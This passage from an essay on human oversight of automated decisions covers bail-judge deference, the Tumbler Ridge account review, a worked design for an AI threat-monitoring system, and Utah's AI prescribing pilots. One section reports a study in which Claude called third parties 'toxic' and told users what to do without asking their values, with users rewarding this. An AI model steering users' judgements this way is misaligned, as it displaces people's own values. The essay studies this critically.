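Elections seem to have a similar effect. In a follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. Public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often but did not make its use more effective.

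American immigration officers provide a starker example. In June 2017, the risk tool they consulted about detention stopped recommending release. It now recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override that recommendation. When they wanted to release somebody, their supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Officers still made every decision, but whoever changed the tool changed many of the results.

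Green (2021) used evidence of this sort to assess 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies assume that people can, agencies have a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. The agency and the company that sold the software can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

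"Cannot" is too strong a word for the bird-watchers or the best tenth of the bail judges, but a policy has to work with ordinary reviewers in ordinary conditions. Green made this point about the people who review Gmail account bans, who "have many cases to review" and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Green would keep human reviewers, but he would require an agency to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that there is evidence the reviewers can do their job, and then to win democratic approval for both. Under most of the legal duties of oversight, having a competent person who can override a system counts in its favour, but Green would give this no weight until someone had tested whether such people catch mistakes.

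### How sound decisions can add up to a loss

Green's argument is about algorithms with faults. Thomas Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, asks what happens when the machine's advice is reliably better than the official's own judgement. The abstract of his essay appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). His argument runs roughly as follows:

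1. If a machine's advice is reliably better than an official's judgement, it is often rational for her to defer to it.
2. Many institutions ask for a justification only from those who depart from a recommendation, which gives her a further reason to defer.
3. Someone who defers in case after case, over a whole career, may lose the ability to judge for herself.
4. Meaningful human control depends on that ability.
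5. So a series of decisions, each of them sound, can destroy human control.

Immanuel Kant thought that people let others think for them because they lack the courage to think for themselves. Thomas Smith says that this diagnosis does not fit the official, who made no mistake at any point and was not a coward. Telling her to think for herself will therefore not help. Only a change to the institution might.

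The second step has some support from Albright's judges. The third is a prediction, and most of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI help in four Polish clinics. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these before the clinics introduced an AI system and in 22% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so the patients may have differed, and spotting a growth is very different from deciding whether an excuse is acceptable. Still, the drop is what one would expect if Thomas Smith were right.

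Officials' loss of skill arguably matters even if the machine is better than they are. Somebody has to notice when the machine goes wrong or when a change in the law makes it out of date, and the experiments suggest that only people who are good at a task add anything useful to a machine's work on it. An institution that let its officials' skills decline would lose the only reviewers likely to improve its decisions.

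Thomas Smith gives another answer, which does not depend on accuracy. When a person decides her own affairs, she can weigh the value of taking part for herself. When an official decides for others, the people affected have a claim to a decision by an office that can answer for it. That claim belongs to the litigant, not the judge, so the judge may not waive it, however good the machine is. She must adopt the machine's analysis and "not merely sign it".

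This is less demanding than Kralik's rule that judges must write the essential parts of their decisions themselves. A judge could presumably adopt an analysis she did not write if she could explain to the losing party why he lost and defend that explanation against his objections. But if the claim belongs to the litigant, may he waive it? An innocent defendant who expected the machine to be more accurate than his judge would have good reason to do so.

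Thomas Smith also points out that a system that prepares the record can determine which questions anybody asks before an official starts to judge, and that checking results will not reveal this. If the officer's file on the tagged man has a heading for previous breaches but none for public transport, she may weigh everything in it very carefully and never think of the bus.

### People who ask a chatbot what to think

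Private users of AI have no supervisor and no form to sign, and may hand over a judgement simply by asking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They used Clio, a tool that has AI rate and summarise conversations so that researchers need not read them. They searched for "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user delegates moral or other value judgements to the AI. They also looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality and ones in which users outsourced value-laden actions.

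The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, so severe cases of delegated value judgement were rarer still. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, the AI called a third person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about. In others, it wrote whole messages for users to send to partners. Some users who sent them later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

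Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though different kinds of people may now be leaving feedback. Users also gave such cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models to please users in the short term could unintentionally encourage the habit.

The study mostly measures potential for harm, since a single transcript rarely shows what somebody did next. It also doesn't test Thomas Smith's prediction. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring is not in itself a problem, and they looked for conversations that might lead people away from the truth or from their own values. Thomas Smith worries about deference that is moderate, sensible and frequent, and a search for severe cases would miss nearly all of it.

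### The Tumbler Ridge account

In one widely reported case, people kept the decision. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account.

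On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old who had used the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself.

Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say that two reviewers believed there was a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Some plaintiffs allege that the public relations team overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that public relations played no part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the cases, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police. No court has yet ruled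 on the claims.

The company had divided the work much as Macnish and the lawmakers recommend. Software detected and classified the messages, and people interpreted them and decided how to respond. The staff argued about the flag instead of simply accepting or dismissing it, so this was not a case of automation bias. Human review kept the judgement with people, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for their decision, writing in a letter that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026).

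It is less clear which part of the judgement went wrong. The staff may have misread the messages, or they may have read them correctly but applied too high a threshold. At the time, OpenAI referred an account only if it found a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer this account under the new criteria. This suggests that the threshold, which someone had chosen before the staff reviewed the account, was at least part of the problem.

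Important cues were also split between the police and OpenAI. The police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, which OpenAI's reviewers presumably did not know. The police did not know about the messages. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of availability, which more skill at interpreting messages could not have fixed.

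A rule that reported every flagged account to the police would have alerted them in this case, but it would also have sent officers to the homes of people who were writing thrillers or venting after a bad day. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Without knowing how many similar accounts reviewers rightly left alone, nobody can tell from one catastrophe whether the reviewers do better or worse than such a rule. Soon after the attack, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued in his column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) for openness about how companies make these decisions.

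People who want a human decision-maker often say that someone must be able to answer for the verdict. Here the parties disagree about who made it. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that the only people looking at companies' safety systems are those who make money from them. According to the legal clinic CIPPIC, Altman and Canada's AI minister discussed in late February letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. People would still do the judging under that arrangement, but they would not work for an employer with a stake in the answer.

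## Designing a monitoring system with AI components

Suppose a messaging service wants to find threats of violence among the million messages its users send each week. Software scans every message, and staff read the ones it flags. A man writes "You're dead on Saturday" to someone who plays for a rival football team. The message could be a joke about the match or a threat to hurt the player.

### One message through five stages

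The service should decide in advance what each stage may pass to the next, and who is responsible for the categories. One arrangement would be:

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who sets the categories and thresholds | What the service records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (software) | The text of one message | "Matches pattern 'intent to injure', confidence 0.7" | Engineers write the patterns and the policy team approves them | Software version, pattern, confidence |
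| Classification (software) | The match and the messages just before it | "Possible threat. Reviewers confirmed 3 in 100 flags like this one" | The policy team defines the categories and a named manager sets the thresholds | Category, estimated probability, thresholds in force |
| Interpretation (reviewer) | The conversation, and anything the sender or recipient has added | "Joke between opponents", "meant seriously" or "cannot tell" | The policy team, in published guidance | What the reviewer read, her conclusion and her reasons |
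| Evaluative judgement (reviewer) | Her interpretation | "Acceptable", "deserves a warning" or "deserves suspension" | Senior managers, in published rules | Verdict, rule applied, reviewer's name |
| Action (reviewer or manager) | The verdict | Nothing, a warning, a suspension or a call to the police | Senior managers, with legal advice | Who authorised it, when, and how to appeal |

An output of "abusive user" from the detector would imply that the man meant what he wrote, that writing it was wrong, and that he is an abusive person. The reviewer's job is to work out whether he meant it and decide whether it was wrong, but no stage has the job of judging his character.

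A confidence score of 0.7 means that the sentence probably fits the pattern, but a hurried reviewer could read it as a 70% chance that somebody is in danger. Only 3% of such messages turn out to be serious, because people often talk to their friends this way. The classification therefore includes how often similar flags turned out to be serious.

Careful wording can also be lost when the system stores its flags. If the man's profile shows "3 previous flags", the next reviewer may read this as a record of offences, even if her colleagues dismissed all three as football talk. The profile should either show each flag's outcome or leave out dismissed flags.

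Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting such a system's inputs, outputs and known weaknesses, each overseer's authority, the thresholds for stepping in and the reasons for decisions. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two people formally shared the oversight, so each might leave it to the other. In the messaging service, the engineers and the policy team could each assume that the other had thought about the thresholds, which is a good reason to make one named manager responsible for them.

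Meng and colleagues suggest recording why an official ignored, checked or escalated an alert. The reasons for dismissing an alert matter as much as the reasons for acting on one. Without them, nobody can tell how lenient the service is, or whether it is equally lenient with everyone.

### The reviewers' time

Suppose 100 of the million messages are real threats and the software, like the detector in the police example, flags 99% of them and 1% of the rest. It will flag 10,098 messages, of which 99 are real threats. Reading the flagged messages at five minutes each takes about 840 hours. If one person can read for 30 hours a week, the service needs 28 reviewers, and each will see a real threat about once every eight and a half hours of reading.

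If the service employs only five reviewers, they have 150 hours in total, or 53 seconds per flag. In that time they can read "You're dead on Saturday" but not the conversation around it. They would then be classifying the message a second time rather than interpreting it, though the service could still truthfully say that a person reviews every flag.

Better detection may cost less than hiring more staff. The engineers should know when a reviewer has dismissed thirty false alarms about football jokes in a week. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. If the reviewers' reports helped the engineers remove half of the false alarms, the service would save about 417 hours of reading a week.

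### Two thresholds

Another way to reduce the load is to set two thresholds on the estimated probability that a message is a real threat. The system dismisses flags below the lower threshold and sends those in between to a reviewer. Above the upper threshold it acts provisionally, in this case by suspending the sender until a reviewer has looked. Suppose the thresholds are 0.02 and 0.9, and the week's flags divide as follows:

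| Estimated probability | What happens | Flags | Real threats among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | The system dismisses the flag | 8,500 | 9 |
| 0.02 to 0.9 | A reviewer decides | 1,558 | 52 |
| Above 0.9 | The system suspends the sender and a reviewer checks | 40 | 38 |

The reviewers now have 1,598 flags to read, including the 40 suspensions. Reading them takes 133 hours, so five people can do it with 17 hours to spare.

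Most of the saving comes from the 8,500 messages that are dismissed for good without anyone reading them. Nine of these dismissals are mistakes, and the people who received those messages get no help. By the threshold rule, 0.02 is the right cutoff only if missing a threat is 49 times as bad as spending five minutes on a harmless message. The service is therefore treating a missed threat as no worse than about four hours of wasted reading, and hardly anyone would agree with that if the threat were to kill someone.

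Lowering the threshold slightly would catch some of the nine missed threats at roughly that rate, but catching all of them would take another 708 hours a week, or 79 hours each. The service may have good reason to stop lowering the threshold at some point. But if the manager picked 0.02 because it suited five reviewers, then the manager based the importance of a missed threat on the staffing budget.

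The upper threshold implies that wrongly suspending someone is nine times as bad as leaving a real threat unanswered until a reviewer reaches it. At that setting, two innocent people a week are suspended, or about 100 a year. The harm to them depends on how long the provisional suspension lasts. Twenty minutes is a nuisance, but three weeks is a punishment that nobody has judged they deserve. The service therefore needs a deadline for review and a rule for what happens if the reviewers miss it. During a backlog, letting suspensions lapse at the deadline would put recipients at risk, while continuing them would punish senders.

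A reviewer who restores a suspended account also takes a risk, because people may blame her if the sender later hurts somebody. Her screen could hide the suspension until she has recorded her own view of the message.

### Catching mistakes

The same precaution works for the machine's estimate. The reviewer reads the conversation, records whether she thinks the man was serious, and only then sees the score. The score therefore can't influence her first judgement, and the service can measure how often it changes her mind and whether the change is an improvement. This order also helps the service check the score's accuracy. The "3 in 100" figure comes from reviewers' conclusions, so it will seem more accurate than it is if reviewers follow the machine.

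However, recording a first view takes extra time, and the reviewer still isn't fully independent, because she knows the software has flagged every message she sees. The service could mix in some unflagged messages, but reviewing these would take time too. With five reviewers, it would probably have time for independent first views in only a random share of cases.

Software can also *abstain*, which means passing a case to a person instead of classifying it. In a Utah state pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the system must send a physician any case that falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Software that monitors messages could abstain when a message is in a language it handles badly or when it has access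 to only part of the conversation.

Software won't abstain from a case it gets confidently wrong. "See you on Saturday" may be terrifying from a violent former partner, but nothing in the words suggests that the case is difficult. Abstaining also lengthens the reviewers' queue, and a developer can make a system look more accurate by letting it abstain from everything hard.

To find threats that the software missed, reviewers have to read some messages that would not otherwise reach them. In their 17 spare hours they could read about 200 a week. If they chose at random from all unread messages, they would find a missed threat about once every ten years. If they chose from the 8,500 dismissed flags, they would find one about once every five weeks. But that sample includes only messages that the software rated at least slightly suspicious, so it would not reveal a threat in slang that was new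 to the software. Reports from recipients are a better way to find those threats. Sampling also means reading the private messages of people whom nobody has good reason to suspect, the kind of intrusion Macnish hoped to prevent by limiting what camera operators could see.

For tagging, Meng and colleagues suggest showing a confidence range around each location, warnings about drift and notes on known signal blind spots. An alert could also distinguish a brief flicker at the boundary from a sustained departure. Messages could carry similar notes, such as "slang not recognised" or "earlier messages missing". These are probably more useful than another number because they give the reviewer something to check. Confidence levels made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. But if a warning appears on nearly every message, reviewers will soon stop reading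 it.

The people affected often know what is missing. Meng and colleagues would let people under supervision send explanations, time-stamped evidence and confirmation from others before a decision is final, not only on appeal. The man could explain that he meant the match, and the other player could confirm it.

Asking has its own dangers, though. Asking the sender warns him that somebody has noticed, which matters if he is planning an attack. A frightened recipient may say it was a joke because the sender is in the room. People who write fluently will also tend to do better. And if a message suggests immediate danger, the service may have to act before it hears an explanation.

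### Utah's staged hand-over

A service can hand over a task in stages. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physician review would have three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample.

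Accounts of physician review in the Utah pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes review by one physician in the first stage and review of a weekly sample in the last. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's own post, which says that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions and that the final sample is 10% a month. In that version, a physician also reviews every case involving a side effect or escalation.

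The machine's task is narrow. It treats only adults, offers only topical treatments such as creams, does not handle severe acne, and chooses from a preapproved list. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the permission is not an endorsement. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs, so an injured patient could hold the company responsible.

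According to the company, moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must also last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Nolla Health had already reported more than 96% agreement before the pilot, slightly above the required level.

Doctronic's renewal pilot suggests the test is still worth running. At launch, the company said its recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The two agreement rates may not measure quite the same thing, and the sample was small.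 The data also came from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

The 91% agreement rate also covers only renewals that the system recommended, so it misses patients whom the system wrongly turned down. It counts a trivial disagreement the same as a dangerous one, which Utah addresses by having each disagreement in the renewal pilot analysed and scored for risk.

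Seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If one patient in 33 had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. After 500 patients without one, the same reasoning rules out only rates above about one in 167. That may be good enough for acne cream, but the renewal pilot covers drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression, and its stages are longer. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

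### What should permit each step, and what should reverse it

The messaging service could copy Utah's stages but not its 95% target. Real threats are so rare among the service's flags that a program could meet that target by dismissing every flag. The service needs to measure separately how many real threats the software would have forwarded.

Suppose the service wants to let the software dismiss low-scoring flags, but requires good evidence that it would pass at least 95% of real threats to reviewers. If reviewers confirm 60 threats and the software would have dismissed none of them, that is enough evidence, because a system that missed 5% of threats would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 60. Reviewers would have to read about 6,100 flags to find 60 threats. Using a tenth of the service's messages, this would take about six weeks, with 84 hours of reading a week. The two-threshold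 system above would not meet the 95% requirement, because it dismisses nine of the 99 threats that the software flags.

In the second stage, the software would dismiss those flags itself, and reviewers would check every dismissal soon afterwards. Before reviewers move to checking only a sample, there should be separate results for each language and type of message, because good results on football jokes could hide bad ones on threats between former partners. Someone who does not benefit from the saving should count the mistakes.

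These tests cover only whether a message is a real threat. They could not justify letting an automated system decide what the sender deserves because, as with the tagged man's warning, no later outcome can show whether the decision was right.

The service should also write down in advance what would move the system back a stage. Obvious triggers include a missed threat that leads to injury and a rise in successful appeals. A new version of the software should start again at the first stage, at least for the tasks it changes, because the existing evidence is about the old version. The same goes for a new use of the flags, such as passing them to the police when they previously led only to a warning.

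The service can return to full review only if it still has people who can do the work. If it lets most of its reviewers go once it reaches the sampling stage, it can't do so when something goes wrong, even if its rules require it.

Institutions may also disagree about when to stop. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes an April 2026 letter in which the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. The state refused, mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal, but kept the power to change or cancel the pilot. That answer was reasonable in the first stage, but the state could not give it in the third, when the board's objection would matter most.

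The state's permission may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and she asked whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device that needs federal review. That legal question would remain even if the system had good results at each stage.

### What each position would allow

People who hold any of the four positions could accept software that detects possible threats. They disagree more sharply about the two thresholds, because the system uses them to dismiss 8,500 flags and suspend 40 people before anyone reviews the cases.

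| Position | Stages a machine may perform | Conditions | Automatic dismissals and suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot make moral judgements | Detection, classification and factual interpretation, such as finding out that there is a match on Saturday | Outputs contain no evaluative words, and a person reaches every verdict herself | Acceptable as sorting and as a short precaution, if nobody treats either as a verdict |
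| Better verdicts justify handing over | Any stage, including judgement, at which the machine does better than the reviewers | Evidence for each type of message, hand-over in stages, and a return to reviewers if results worsen | Acceptable if they lead to less harm than the reviewers would |
| Accuracy does not give a machine the right to judge | Detection, classification and interpretation, and perhaps minor verdicts such as warnings | Someone entitled to decide has delegated the task, the sender gets reasons and a hearing, and a named person answers for the result. A person makes any decision in the Non-Delegable Core | Dismissals need published standards and a way for recipients to object. Suspensions need a prompt hearing |
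| Machines should detect and people should judge | Detection and classification | Reviewers have the time, information and power to disagree, and decide before anything happens to the sender | Dismissals need regular sampling. Suspensions are acceptable only in emergencies, with a deadline for review |
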